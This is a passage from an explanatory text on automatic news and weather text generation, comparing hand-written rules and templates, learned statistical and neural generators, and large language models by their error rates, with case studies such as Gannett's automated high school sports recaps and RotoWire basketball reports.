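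Reiter (2017), in *How do I Build an NLG System*, recommends that other developers read the code, that the team keep a large collection of test inputs with the expected outputs, that software scan every text for faults such as misspellings, and that people read samples. Random variation makes it harder to test against expected outputs, because a test must accept several correct answers. His advice draws on experience with BabyTalk, whose team spent a few months debugging its program for nursing shift summaries, mostly on stored data. Many of the nurses' complaints in the live trial were still about bugs.

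### Tracing a word back to its rule

The strongest argument for writing templates and rules by hand is that a person can explain every word of the output. If a captain objects to "gales" in the Frobisher Bay forecast, an engineer can find the rule that produces the word at 35 knots and the 35-knot wind speed that the forecaster entered for that evening. Any error must be in the forecaster's number, the rule's threshold or its choice of word, and an engineer can correct each in one place.

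The correction also lasts, since the same data will produce the corrected sentence until somebody edits the rule again. Rerunning the old test cases after every edit shows whether it broke anything else. Reiter (2025), in *Natural Language Generation*, argues that rules therefore suit clients who need exactly specified behaviour, and that such a system, software bugs aside, will never go "off the rails". He admits that writing the rules for a large system can be daunting. *Natural Language Generation* (2025), a separate chapter with the same title as his book, still ranks rules and templates as the most reliable choice for news text that no one will rework.

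In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems*, Warczyński, Lango and Dušek (2025) tested how easily faulty rules can be repaired. They had a language model write the rules as short pieces of code, typically five lines long, from a benchmark that pairs simple facts with sentences. An experienced programmer then fixed the code behind five faulty texts, taking three minutes each on average and using no AI. All five texts came out right, and automatic quality scores for the whole test set did not fall. However, only five repairs were tested, and a small side effect would barely change an average over the whole test set.

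In a sample of 75 texts from the experiment, 13 percent contained a major claim that the data did not support, although every word came from a readable rule. The researchers think that some of these claims were already in the example sentences from which the model had written the rules. People can also put unsupported claims into rules. Anyone who finds such a claim can delete it, but finding it in advance is hard when there are more than 110,000 rules, as there were here. Tracing a claim to its rule also doesn't help when the data are wrong, as in the researchers' example, "Mozart was born in 1756 in Vienna", since Mozart was born in Salzburg.

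### Gannett's high school recaps

In August 2023 Gannett, the largest newspaper publisher in the United States, began running automatic recaps of high school games in six or seven of its markets. The software came from Lede AI, a small Ohio company whose chief executive, Jay Allred, also runs the local news site Richland Source. Axios' *Dispatch pauses AI sports writing program* (2023) reports that the *Columbus Dispatch* and other Gannett papers published dozens of recaps within several days.

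In On the Media's *The Story Behind Gannett's AI Debacle*, Allred said the recaps came from a template system, though many critics thought generative AI had written them. The program took results from ScoreStream, a service where fans often submit scores, and sorted each game into a scenario, such as a close game, a blowout or a comeback. It then picked a prewritten template for that scenario and filled in the details. Allred said a person had written every word and two others had checked it.

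A *Dispatch* soccer report of 19 August opened with the slot names WINNING_TEAM_MASCOT and LOSING_TEAM_MASCOT, in double brackets, where the two teams' mascots should have been. Other reports gave the same information in each of their first two sentences. Engadget quotes one from Tennessee that reported Hardin County's 48-12 win over Memphis Business in both. Anyone who read either report before publication would have seen the error.

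Allred said these errors came from custom code written for Gannett. Awful Announcing (2023) quotes him admitting that his company had tested it less thoroughly than usual in order to be ready for the opening night of the football season. The standard templates had been in use for years, but the new code around them failed within days. Gannett did not answer when Axios asked whether its newsrooms had reviewed the recaps before publication. The *Dispatch*'s principles required staff to check AI-generated content for accuracy.

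The phrases that made the recaps notorious were not caused by bugs. The *Dispatch* called a football game a "close encounter of the athletic kind", and Bend Bulletin's *Gannett halts AI-written sports recaps after readers mocked the stories* (2023) quotes a description of a scoreboard that "was in hibernation in the fourth quarter", meaning that nobody scored. KSL's *Gannett to pause AI experiment after botched high school sports articles*, a CNN story, found "cruise-control" wins and teams that "took victory away from" others in paper after paper, and recaps that gave the date several times in a few paragraphs. The On the Media interviewer searched Richland Source and found more than 140 articles from that year with the "close encounter" phrase or a similar one. Allred conceded that the phrase had been in the company's code for years.

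The technology site Futurism found the phrase "suffocating defense" in the opening sentences of stories from four different publishers. Lede AI's website had promised thousands of variations, so that no two stories would look the same. If a paper runs ten stories about one-sided games on a Friday night and the program picks each opening at random from 20, there is a 93 percent chance that at least two will open the same way. To bring that chance below half, the company would need to write and test about 70 openings for that one scenario. The people who checked the phrases probably saw each one once, on a list, where a strained joke is easier to forgive than it is for readers who see it every week.

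In all four games with a "suffocating defense," the losing side failed to score (4-0, 30-0, 21-0 and 35-0). The phrase apparently stood for a zero in the data. It was a small invention by a person, which the rule then repeated. A soccer team can also fail to score by missing an open goal, and nobody connected with the program had watched the match. The critics quoted in this coverage did not point to a wrong winner or score. This is only weak support for Allred's claim that the results were accurate, because the critics were collecting bad sentences, not checking results that fans had sent in.

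No programming could have resolved the complaint about missing names. TheWrap's *Gannett Pauses Use of AI-Written Stories After Brutal Social Media Pushback* reports that the recaps generally mentioned no players, and quotes Steven Cavendish, a Nashville public media executive, who called one "a box score in word form". Allred said no high school data set existed from which the company could confidently report players' names. A Gannett sportswriter quoted by Engadget said names mattered because parents and uncles read and keep these stories for the children's names.

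By 28 August Gannett had paused the recaps in all its markets. The *Dispatch* corrected several and added a note about errors in "coding, programming or style". Futurism noticed that some Gannett papers were still publishing similar stories after the announcement. Lede AI deleted the phrases that readers had mocked, which Allred said was as simple as taking them out of the database. He also said he should have started with one newspaper, checked every story, and added more papers each week. Gannett later returned to AI-assisted sports reporting, and Awful Announcing quoted its promise of "human oversight at every step".

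In December, Richland Source (2023) announced that Lede AI would give each market its own set of phrases. Readers in Ohio and Tennessee should then see fewer identical sentences, as long as the company tests each set before using it to report Friday night games.

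## Training a generator on past reports

Writing rules by hand takes a long time. The Aberdeen group spent roughly twelve person-months on the part of SumTime-Mousam that words the forecasts, not counting the time it spent consulting experts. Forecasting companies and sports sites keep thousands of old reports along with the data behind them. From about 2007 to 2023, researchers tried to build systems that would learn the writers' choices from these archives, without hand-written rules.

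### Counting forecasters' choices

Belz, in *Probabilistic Generation of Weather Forecast Texts*, splits text generation into listing the possible wordings and deciding when to use each one. Listing is much quicker, so Belz did that partly by hand and used statistics to make the decisions. The statistics came from 2,123 wind statements in the Aberdeen collection of marine forecasts.

A simple program cut the statements into phrases, and Belz wrote rules for combining them. The rules don't rank the possible wordings, and for the most complicated input they allow about 1.6 × 10³¹ different sentences. Another program then worked out which rules would have produced each sentence in the archive and counted how often each rule occurred. Belz's *Automatic Generation of Weather Forecast Texts Using Comprehensive Probabilistic Generation-Space Models* gives the resulting probabilities for seven ways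 of introducing a gust speed. They are 86 percent for "gusts", 9 percent for "with gusts to" and less than 2 percent for each of the other five, including "gusting".

The best version of the generator took the most likely rule at every step. Searching for the sentence whose choices were most likely as a whole worked worse. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its choices, so every extra choice lowers it, and the search favours short sentences. The forecasts it produced averaged 7.5 words, against 11.3 for the human ones, and often left out details such as the time of a change.

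In the data for 5 October 2000, a south-southwest wind turned to the south-southeast and then became light and variable by midnight. The human forecaster and both programs began with "SSW 16-20" and worded the two changes like this.

| Writer | The turn | The drop |
|---|---|---|
| Human forecaster | "gradually backing SSE" | "falling variable 4-8 by late evening" |
| SumTime-Mousam | "gradually backing SSE" | "becoming variable 10 or less by midnight" |
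| Belz's best version | "backing SSE for a time" | "falling variable 4-8 by late evening" |

Nine experienced readers of marine forecasts scored the overall quality of the texts from 0 to 5. They gave Belz's best version 3.59, SumTime-Mousam 3.82 and the original human forecasts 3.22. In another test, 14 readers scored the language from 1 to 7, giving 4.79, 4.61 and 4.50 in the same order. No difference was statistically significant in either test, though Belz argues that the two together suggest readers preferred the program to the forecasters. Belz built the generator in under a month and estimated that two more months would be enough to add the wave forecasts and layout that SumTime-Mousam also produced.

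That is a large saving, but the tests covered only the wording, since every program received facts that a human forecaster had already selected. No one asked readers what time they thought the wind would change. SumTime-Mousam's builders chose "by midnight" because people agree on its meaning. Belz's program wrote "by late evening" because the forecasters often did, and it had no information about whether readers agree on what that phrase means.

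### Ten systems and the same wind forecasts

*System Building Cost vs. Output Quality in Data-To-Text Generation* (Belz and Kow, 2009) compared ten generators built with different amounts of human work. People wrote all the rules for one of them, SumTime-Mousam. Five were versions of Belz's generator, with hand-written rules and, in all but one, learned preferences. Two others linked a grammar of the data, written by the builders, to a grammar of English that software worked out from the archive. The last two used translation software that treated the data as a foreign language and learned everything from examples.

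The 22 readers were university colleagues with no background in language technology. They rated forecasts for 22 different days on clarity and readability, from 1 to 7. The researchers also calculated BLEU, an automatic score of how many words and short word sequences a text shares with a human text for the same data. A score of 1 means complete overlap. The BLEU column covers more forecasts than the ratings do.

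| Generator | Clarity | Readability | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| SumTime-Mousam | 6.06 | 6.18 | 0.44 |
| Human forecasters | 5.79 | 5.93 | 1.00 |
| Belz: likeliest rule at each step | 5.79 | 5.63 | 0.65 |
| Linked grammars, structured data | 5.79 | 5.70 | 0.64 |
| Linked grammars, plain data | 5.72 | 5.84 | 0.62 |
| Belz: random choice, weighted by probability | 5.29 | 5.56 | 0.52 |
| Belz: likeliest word pairs | 5.29 | 5.29 | 0.56 |
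| Belz: likeliest sentence as a whole | 4.90 | 5.34 | 0.57 |
| Belz: random choice, no learning | 4.43 | 4.52 | 0.27 |
| Translation, plain data | 3.70 | 3.93 | 0.50 |
| Translation, structured data | 2.79 | 2.77 | 0.34 |

Readers ranked the hand-built system, SumTime-Mousam, first, but it came eighth out of ten on BLEU, behind one of the translation systems that readers could barely follow. The statements for 5 October suggest why. SumTime-Mousam wrote "by midnight" and "10 or less", which are clear, but it lost points because the forecaster had written "by late evening" and "4-8". A learned system picks up the forecasters' habits, which raises its BLEU score.

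The readers' ratings give a fairer picture. The linked grammars did about as well as the human forecasters with much less hand-written material, so Belz and Kow conclude that automating more of the work doesn't necessarily lower quality. Quality did fall when the systems had no hand-written rules at all. For 5 October, one translation system produced a text that began "GUSTS SSW 16-20 by evening steadily less gusts", although its input contained no gusts. That sentence is too garbled for anyone to act on, but a fluent one with an invented gust might have scored well, because the readers were not rating accuracy.

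### Basketball reports from a neural network

The next learned systems were neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers. They did very well on one public collection of weather forecasts, but Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017), in *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*, point out that the forecasts averaged only 29 words and that a program had probably written at least some of them. The networks may partly have been learning to imitate that program's rules.

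Wiseman and colleagues released a harder data set, RotoWire. It pairs about 4,900 professional reports on NBA games, written for fantasy basketball players, with the statistics tables for each game. The reports average 337 words, and each game has an average of 628 records, such as Russell Westbrook scoring 50 points.

Training works one word at a time. The network receives the table and the beginning of a human report, and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word the reporter wrote, so it is 0.7 for a probability of one half and 3.0 for one in twenty. The training program adjusts the network's numbers slightly to reduce the penalty, then moves on to the next word, and goes through about a million words of reports. To help with names and numbers, the researchers added a switch that lets the network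 copy a value from the table.

The generated text reads like a sports reporter's work. One report on Utah's 117-91 win over Houston correctly uses phrases like "19 percent from deep", but it gives both teams the same win-loss record, says the Rockets out-rebounded themselves, and says they won at home when they actually lost in Salt Lake City.

To measure such errors, the researchers trained a second program to pick out names and numbers from a report, guess how they are related, and check the result against the table. From "Miami Heat" and "95", it should infer that Miami scored 95 points. They compared the networks with a template system that wrote eight sentences per report: one on the result, one on each of the six top scorers, and a closing one. On the test games, 99.3 percent of the facts extracted from the template's reports matched the table, against 71.8 percent for the best network.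 The template's reports also contained about 50 correct facts per game, compared with 13 for the network's.

The checking program made mistakes too. Only 92 percent of the facts it extracted from human reports matched the table, and it found about 60 percent of the facts it should have. The data set and the scoring code also contained bugs. In *Data-to-Text Generation with Content Selection and Planning*, Puduppully, Dong and Lapata (2018) recalculated the scores without these bugs and got 99.9 percent for the template and 74.8 percent for the network, so the finding still holds.

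That figure slightly overstates the template's accuracy. The template's closing sentence always said that one team would next play the Dallas Mavericks at home and that the other would travel to play the Bulls, regardless of the actual schedule. The check covers only facts that have a counterpart in the table, so these invented fixtures barely lowered the template's score.

It is less clear whether the template was less fluent. It scored 6.8 on BLEU (here on a scale of 0 to 100), against 14.5 for the best network, but BLEU had already proved misleading for a hand-built system in the wind forecasts, and the raters in the 2017 study did not see the template's reports. Puduppully and colleagues showed the template's reports to raters, who found them as coherent as the 2017 network's and more grammatical. The raters found both systems' reports far worse than the human ones.

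### Why imitation teaches invention

Reporters include facts that are not in the data table. One RotoWire report, on a Houston win over Denver, mentions that Dwight Howard had just missed 11 games with a knee injury and that Houston had won six of its last seven. Wang (2020) estimates in *Revisiting Challenges in Data-to-Text Generation with Fact Grounding* that the table supports only about 60 percent of the reports' content.

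| Type of unsupported statement | Share |
|---|---|
| History, such as recent form or career highs | 44% |
| Schedule, such as the next opponent | 21% |
| Events during the game, such as a late winning shot | 15% |
| Judgements, such as who carried the team | 15% |
| Combined statistics for several players | 6% |

Training penalises the network for giving these statements a low probability. Suppose one report in five says that a star has just returned from injury, and nothing in the table distinguishes those games from the others. The network's average penalty is 0.93 if it gives the remark a probability of 1 percent, and 0.50, the lowest possible, if it gives it 20 percent. A network that never mentioned injuries would make fewer false statements but receive a higher penalty, so training pushes it towards mentioning them as often as reporters do, regardless of who was injured.

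The network mostly chooses likely words, so a remark that occurs in one report in five may seldom appear in its output. But reporters usually end by mentioning the next game, so the network tends to do so too. Such a sentence needs an opponent and a day, and the network fills in whatever is most likely. It makes up claims about recent winning streaks in the same way. One generated report on a Golden State win over Boston says that the Warriors had won five of their last six games and that Boston would host the 76ers on Friday, but the input contained only the game being reported.

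The copying switch doesn't prevent this, because it is trained on the same reports. The network learns to copy a reporter's number when it is in the table and to produce one itself when it isn't. The automatic scores don't penalize invented numbers either. Wang notes that the checking program ignores an invented streak because it finds no matching record, while BLEU may even go up, since human reports are full of similar phrases.

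This also explains why imitation worked better for wind. Belz's training data paired each statement with exactly the readings the forecaster had mentioned, so the data could account for nearly all of the text. At the other extreme, Wiseman and colleagues tried a larger collection of basketball stories written by fans, which often digress from the statistics. All their networks did so badly on it that the researchers dropped it from the main comparison.

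### Planning before writing

Puduppully and colleagues returned to the older idea of choosing the facts before writing the sentences. Their first network picks records from the table and orders them, for example the Celtics' 105 points, the Pacers' 99 and Isaiah Thomas's 23. A second network writes the report from that list. To get example plans for training, they ran the checking program on the human-written reports and recorded which facts it found and in what order.

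The share of extracted facts that matched the table rose from 74.8 to 87.5 percent, and the reports were less repetitive. Raters who checked sentences against the statistics found 0.90 contradicted facts per sentence, compared with 1.09 for the 2017 network. The new sentences also contained more facts, so the share of facts that were contradicted fell from about 25 to 16 percent, compared with 3 percent for the template.

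When the researchers gave the writing network plans taken from the human reports, which are about as good as a plan can be, accuracy rose only from 87.5 to 89.2 percent. This indicates that better planning could prevent few of the remaining errors, because the writing network had still learned from complete human reports, including their mentions of injuries and streaks.

In *Data-to-text Generation with Macro Planning*, Puduppully and Lapata (2021) planned whole paragraphs instead of single facts. For a baseball report, the plan might be a paragraph on the winning pitcher followed by one on the fourth and fifth innings. They scored several systems again with the same check, on basketball and on about 1,700 baseball games. The figures are the percentages of extracted facts that matched the data.

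| Generator | Basketball | Baseball |
|---|---|---|
| Template | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Network without a plan (improved 2017 design) | 82.6 | 91.3 |
| Plan of single facts | 87.6 | 81.3 |
| Plan of paragraphs | 97.6 | 94.4 |

Planning a report fact by fact improved the generated basketball reports but worsened the baseball reports, which are longer and follow the course of play. Planning it paragraph by paragraph improved both, and in basketball the results nearly matched those of the template system.

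Their own sample report shows the kind of errors that a score in the nineties can miss. It says that Tampa Bay beat the Boston Red Sox to complete a three-game sweep, and two paragraphs later that the Red Sox had won six of their last seven games. This is impossible, because a team that has just lost three in a row can have won at most four of its last seven. The plan for that paragraph listed only the two teams, so the network filled in the rest from patterns learned in training. Two other paragraphs describe the same Red Sox rally in the fifth inning, and one of them says that Jed Lowrie walked twice during it.

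People checking the facts find far more errors than the automatic check does. In *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems* (Thomson and Reiter, 2020), basketball fans marked the mistakes in 21 generated stories and found an average of 20.9 per story for the 2018 planning system and 20.3 for the 2017 network. Each system had only seven stories, all about different games, so these figures can't show which was better, but they cast doubt on the large gain on the automatic check. Thomson and Reiter think published sports stories would need to average fewer than one error each.

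The scores may also overstate the networks' ability somewhat, because a network could have been trained on a report of the same game it was tested on. According to *Learning to Select, Track, and Generate for Data-to-Text* (2019), some RotoWire games have two reports, and sometimes one is in the training data and the other in the test data.

### Removing what the table cannot support

Unsupported sentences in the training reports may teach a generator to invent facts, so Wang tried removing them. A program matched the numbers in each report to the table and kept only the passages with at least one match. Wang also added 2,600 newer games and put more statistics in the tables, such as each team's points in the first half, which reporters often mention and the network previously had to work out. The average report shrank from 334 words to 206.

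Cleaning the reports without changing the games or the networks raised accuracy on the automatic check by a modest 2.7 points on average. The check can't detect invented streaks, which the cleaning was meant to remove, so Wang also read the reports that two systems trained on the cleaned data had written for 30 games. Only about 3 percent of their sentences made claims with no basis in the table, but between 9 and 12 percent misreported the table, for example by giving Joel Embiid's 22 points to his teammate Jahlil Okafor. The better system, which had also been trained to put the numbers back into the right cells of an empty table, reached 95.7 percent on the automatic check.

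Deleting sentences from the training reports can also make the output formulaic. One network trained on the cleaned reports always followed the same template, giving the score and then announcing which team "were the superior shooters", and it could still make mistakes.

### The move to pretrained language models

Networks trained only on match reports had to learn English and basketball from a few thousand examples. Puduppully and Lapata had already used GPT-2, a language model trained on general web text, for the side task of deciding whether "the fourth" in a baseball report meant an inning. When it identified an inning, it was right 98 percent of the time. *Data-to-text Generation with Variational Sequential Planning* (2022) built on their approach, but by then many researchers were starting from pretrained models like GPT-2 and training them further on reports.

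From about 2023, large language models that follow instructions replaced most of these systems in research. They can be told to write from a table without needing an archive of past reports.

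## Using a large language model as the writer

To build a generator from a large language model, a developer mainly has to write instructions, including the length and style of the report. These go in a document called the prompt, along with the data, for example a list of plays with the time, team and score. The model adds to the prompt one word or part of a word at a time, and each addition depends on the instructions, the data and the text it has written so far.

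In *Input Matters*, Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter (2025) wrote a fairly typical prompt for reports on NBA games. It gave the model a role, steps to follow, limits on the output and a description of the tone. They adjusted the wording over several trials.

An engineer can trace the word "gales" in a rule-based forecast back to a rule, but nobody can do this with a language model's words, because the model produces every sentence using the same billions of adjustable numbers. If a captain objects to a word, the developer can add a line to the prompt, but that line may also change sentences in other reports, and the only way to find out is to generate many reports and read them. Sundararajan and colleagues had their models always choose the most likely next word, which makes the output more repeatable, but one extra play in the data can still change the whole report.

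A language model also follows instructions less reliably than a program follows rules. In the basketball experiment, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B added up individual players' points although the prompt told it not to, and had trouble keeping to the 450-word limit.

In return, the developer doesn't have to foresee every combination of facts. The earnings template described earlier produced "Profit rose and missed forecasts" because nobody had thought of that case. A language model will usually write "but" there, because the earnings stories in its training text do.

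### Errors per text in weather, ice hockey and other data

In 2024 Zdeněk Kasner and Ondřej Dušek tested three small models on fresh records from public sources, which were unlikely to have been in their training data. Between 76 and 86 percent of the generated texts contained at least one error. Song and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer models on the same five kinds of data, using 100 test records of each kind and no worked examples in the prompt.

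Because there were no human-written texts to compare the results with, GPT-5.1, a more recent OpenAI model, checked each text against its data and marked anything incorrect, misleading or impossible to verify. Three people did the same for 240 of the texts, and their ranking of the systems closely matched GPT-5.1's.

The table gives the average number of errors per text. Qwen3 is a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The figures in billions show how many adjustable numbers each version has.

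| Writer | Weather | Ice hockey | Phones | Charts | Encyclopedia facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.76 | 0.37 | 1.05 | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 2.53 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 3.37 | 0.59 | 1.17 | 1.20 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 6.10 | 1.38 | 1.22 | 2.11 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion, after extra training | 4.47 | 0.03 | 0.87 | 0.36 | 0.10 |

GPT-4.1 made 37 errors in 100 ice hockey summaries and 76 in 100 weather reports. These are far fewer errors than the models of 2024 made, but the weather error rate would still be high for a weather service. At that rate, the nearly 15,000 texts that the Met Office's program could write in a minute would contain more than 11,000 errors, although some would be misleading phrases rather than false statements.

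Weather was the hardest subject for every system except GPT-4.1, which did worst on phone descriptions. Data length can't be the whole reason, because the chart data were slightly longer on average. Each chart was a single series of numbers, while a weather report has to condense several measurements at many points in time. A phrase like "mostly dry until Thursday" depends on dozens of figures.

The last row of the table shows the effect of training a small model on a larger model's texts. Song and colleagues first trained the 32-billion-parameter model on about 40,000 pairs of general-knowledge facts and human-written sentences. This model then wrote texts for 100 other ice hockey records, and for tens of thousands of smaller or slightly altered records made from them. The 1.7-billion-parameter model, trained on these texts, made 3 errors in 100 summaries, less than a tenth of GPT-4.1's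 total. Its summaries covered nearly as much of the data as the larger model's.

The same method helped much less with weather, possibly because it produced only 2,200 weather training examples, compared with 51,000 for ice hockey. The researchers also suspect that it helps less when the task requires heavy summarising. Training the small model only on the general-knowledge pairs raised its errors from 6.10 to 16.66 per weather report, so practice at turning data into text doesn't necessarily carry over to a new subject.

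The errors that remained after training were mostly misreadings. Averaged over the five subjects, the small model made 0.05 uncheckable statements per text, down from 0.53 before training, but it still got 1.13 facts wrong. The larger models got between 0.14 and 0.50 wrong. Wang's basketball networks, trained on cleaned reports, also invented little but misread many figures.

### Thirty basketball games in three formats

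Sundararajan and colleagues studied how the layout of the data affects errors. They had two language models summarize 30 NBA games from December 2024 and January 2025, after both models were released, so neither could have learned the results in training. The input was the play-by-play record, which has more than 450 plays per game. A person marked every error in the 180 summaries and found 3,312, or about 18 per summary.

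The researchers prepared the data for each game in three formats. The unstructured version kept the website's descriptions, such as "L. James makes 3-pt jump shot from 25 ft". The table version split each play into labelled columns for the player, the action, the distance and both teams' running scores. The JSON version used a common data notation that labels each value and groups related values. The results table gives errors per 100 words and the input size in tokens, which are the words and parts of words that a model reads.

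| Format | Size of input (tokens) | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstructured | 13,000 | 7.05 | 6.04 |
| Table | 28,000 | 3.20 | 2.92 |
| JSON | 70,000 to 80,000 | 2.17 | 2.14 |

JSON cut the error rate by 69 percent for Llama and 65 percent for Qwen, but it made the input five or six times longer, which raises the cost of each report. Part of the gain probably came from the names, because the unstructured version gave players' initials and Qwen sometimes filled them in with the wrong person. In one summary it put Frank Ntilikina and Christian Wood in a game between Cleveland and Houston, though neither played for either team.

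Even with JSON, a summary of average length would contain roughly nine to eleven errors. Basketball fans found about 20 per story in the older neural networks' reports, but those reports came from different data, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Thomson and Reiter think publication would require fewer than one error per story, and both figures are well above that.

Llama got more numbers wrong than Qwen did, mainly because it included more numbers. It used 8 to 12 to describe a quarter of a game, and Qwen used 5 or 6. Going by the error counts for all three formats together, about one number in five was wrong for each model.

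Many of the wrong numbers were ones the models had to calculate. Llama reported a 10-0 run in a period when the teams scored 6 and 7 points. It credited LeBron James and Anthony Davis with a combined 63 points when they had 77, and said a shot tied a game at 130-129. Both models also credited James with baskets scored by his less famous teammate Dalton Knecht. Other errors were subtler. Qwen wrote that Davis made two free throws to tie a game at 123, but the first tied the game and the second put his team ahead.

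One annotator marked all the summaries, and a second checked only nine. The two agreed on 96 percent of the number errors but on only 31 percent of the subjective phrases, such as "pivotal moment". The counts of number errors are therefore the most reliable part of the result.

### When the data contradict what the model has learned

A match report may have to include a surprising fact, such as a clear favourite losing 6-0. A model trained on years of sports pages might replace that fact with a more usual one. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, using lists of one to nine facts about Czech and Slovak people, places and events. For most lists, they made a false version by swapping in other real names, dates and places, and a fictional version with invented ones. In one false list, the Battle of White Mountain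 took place in 2013 instead of 1620.

Nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, wrote up all 2,847 lists in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a small Slavic language. Another model then scored how faithful each text was to its list, from 1 to 5. For the lists that existed in all three versions, the average score was 4.49 for true facts, 4.46 for fictional ones and 4.44 for false ones, a difference between true and false of about 1 percent of the scale. Using a less reliable judge, Kochelka and colleagues measured a difference three to four times as large.

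There were exceptions. Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620 as the date of the battle, although it had been told to use only the listed facts and keep every value. It also rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl, because Kryl had not been born yet. Adding an explicit instruction not to correct the data barely changed the average scores.

The finding is reassuring for a newsroom that has a surprising but true result to report, but it also means that a language model is a poor safeguard against bad data. A model this faithful to its data would probably have repeated AP's false report of a 71 percent fall in Netflix shares. The publisher could ask the model to check the data separately, but the models did badly at that too. Asked to sort the lists into true, false and fictional, the best model got 54 percent right, while guessing would have got about 33. A model might do better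 on famous companies than on Czech local history, but most automated stories are about small companies and minor matches.

The lists of facts were also far shorter than the data for a basketball game, and scores generally fell as the number of facts rose. The output language affected scores more than whether the input facts were true. The smallest models averaged 4.70 in English and 1.43 in Upper Sorbian, partly because the judge also penalised texts in the wrong language, while the largest still averaged 4.85 in Upper Sorbian. A weather agency that publishes in a small language should therefore test its model in that language.

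### Forecasting and writing in one step

In *WeatherSyn*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) used weather maps instead of a table as input. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B, an open-weight model that accepts images, on 6,344 pairs of maps and expert-written forecasts for 31 American cities. The maps show twelve quantities, such as temperature and wind, around a city on the day of the forecast, and the forecasts cover the next four days.

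The team then had the trained model write 40 versions of each report. They kept the daily passages whose statements about the weather all matched the expert's, and trained the model again with these added. Finally, they trained it to prefer its best versions to its worst. The researchers report that the final model beat larger commercial models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, even for cities that were not in its training data. Every model received a list of the topics to cover for each day, taken from the expert's report, so the test didn't show whether any of them could choose what to report.

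WeatherSyn makes its own forecast from weather maps as it writes. The maps don't show whether it will rain on Thursday, so nobody can check a sentence about Thursday against them. If it predicts rain and none falls, the model may have predicted the weather badly or worded a good prediction badly, and the text won't show which. A service that generates its text from a numerical forecast can find out by comparing the text with the forecast.

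The training also rewarded agreement with the experts' forecasts rather than with the actual weather, so a model that copied their mistakes would have scored well. The maps came from a reconstruction of past weather, and a daily service would need a different source. The approach may be useful where no numerical forecast is available, but weather services already have one.

### How old the tested models are

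None of these studies used the strongest models of December 2026 to write the texts. The basketball results are for Llama-3.1-70B, released in July 2024, and Qwen2.5-72B, released in September 2024, both now more than two years old. GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025. Zheng and colleagues compared their system with GPT-5.2-Thinking and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which were about a year old by December 2026, but that comparison tested forecasting as much as writing.

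Kochelka and colleagues tested the most recent of the models used as writers, including Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, but these are open-weight models and much weaker than the best. The study used two much stronger models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, only to score other models' texts. The best current models therefore probably make fewer errors than these figures suggest. A publisher would have to test them on its own data to find out how many fewer, and whether they still miscount a scoring run.

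### Who works out the largest lead

A publisher can also reduce errors by giving the model less to do. The model can do everything, only phrase facts that ordinary code has worked out, or only polish a complete text generated by rules. None of these studies compares the three designs, so the comparison here is based on the kinds of error they found.

Sports reports often mention the largest lead in a match. No single row of a play-by-play record contains it, so it has to be calculated by subtracting the scores after every play and keeping the biggest difference. The table covers 52 seconds of overtime from the Atlanta Hawks' 134-132 win over the Los Angeles Lakers, using data from Sundararajan and colleagues.

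| Time left | Play | Lakers | Hawks | Lakers minus Hawks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3:05 | Hawks lose the ball | 122 | 123 | −1 |
| 2:56 | Davis makes a free throw | 123 | 123 | 0 |
| 2:56 | Davis makes another | 124 | 123 | +1 |
| 2:33 | Trae Young scores for the Hawks | 124 | 125 | −1 |
| 2:13 | James makes a three-pointer | 127 | 125 | +2 |

The team that lost had the largest lead in this stretch, two points. Soon afterwards Young tied the score, and a three-pointer by Gabe Vincent put the Lakers ahead by three, so the largest lead in overtime changes as play goes on.

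When the model does everything, it receives the whole record and has to find the largest of more than 450 differences while it writes. If it reports a lead of nine points for the wrong team, the sentence will read as well as a correct one, and an editor would have to redo the subtraction to notice. The false 10-0 run shows that this kind of mistake does happen. Newer models can also write and run a short program to get the answer, which is much safer than calculating while writing. But if the model writes a new program for every game, each one needs to be checked.

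**Code does the calculations and the model writes the text.** A developer writes the program once. For each play in the record, the program subtracts one team's score from the other's, and it keeps the highest and lowest results with the time and score at each. The model receives perhaps twenty lines such as "Largest lead: Lakers, 2 points, 127-125, 2:13 left in overtime" instead of the 450 plays.

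The code can be wrong too. A programmer might measure the lead only from the winner's side, and the program would then report that the Hawks led by one and miss the Lakers' lead. Testing the program on one game in which the losing team led at some point would expose the bug, and correcting it once would fix every later report. The code also needs the checks on input data described earlier.

The model's remaining task is close to the one Kochelka and colleagues set, turning a few facts into a few sentences. Among the lists that the two largest models took to be true, they added unsupported information in 0.6 percent of texts. At most 2.6 percent had any factual fault, including missing facts, wrong names and confused relations. At that rate, up to 23 percent of match reports made of ten such passages would contain a fault. Telling the model to use only the listed facts helps but does not guarantee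 compliance, as Llama's forbidden sums show. The list makes checking easier, because software can compare every number in the report with its roughly twenty lines.

The drawback is that people must again decide which facts matter. If nobody has written code to detect a comeback, the report won't mention even a dramatic one. Sundararajan and colleagues' JSON format is a compromise in which code only sorts the plays and the model chooses among them. It removed about two thirds of the errors, which suggests that moving work from the model into code makes reports more accurate.

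Some facts aren't in the match record, like Alex Morgan's retirement, which ESPN's recap left out. News articles can supply them, but using them introduces other errors. *SUMMIR* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o and three other models to extract facts from 7,900 articles on 800 matches. For a sample of matches, an automatic check carried out by GPT-4o itself found that the articles supported 95 to 97 percent of GPT-4o's items, while another automatic check gave it a score of 60 to 72 percent. Finding the right articles was also difficult, because searches returned reports of earlier matches between the same teams as well. About one in nine of the articles that the best small filter accepted was irrelevant.

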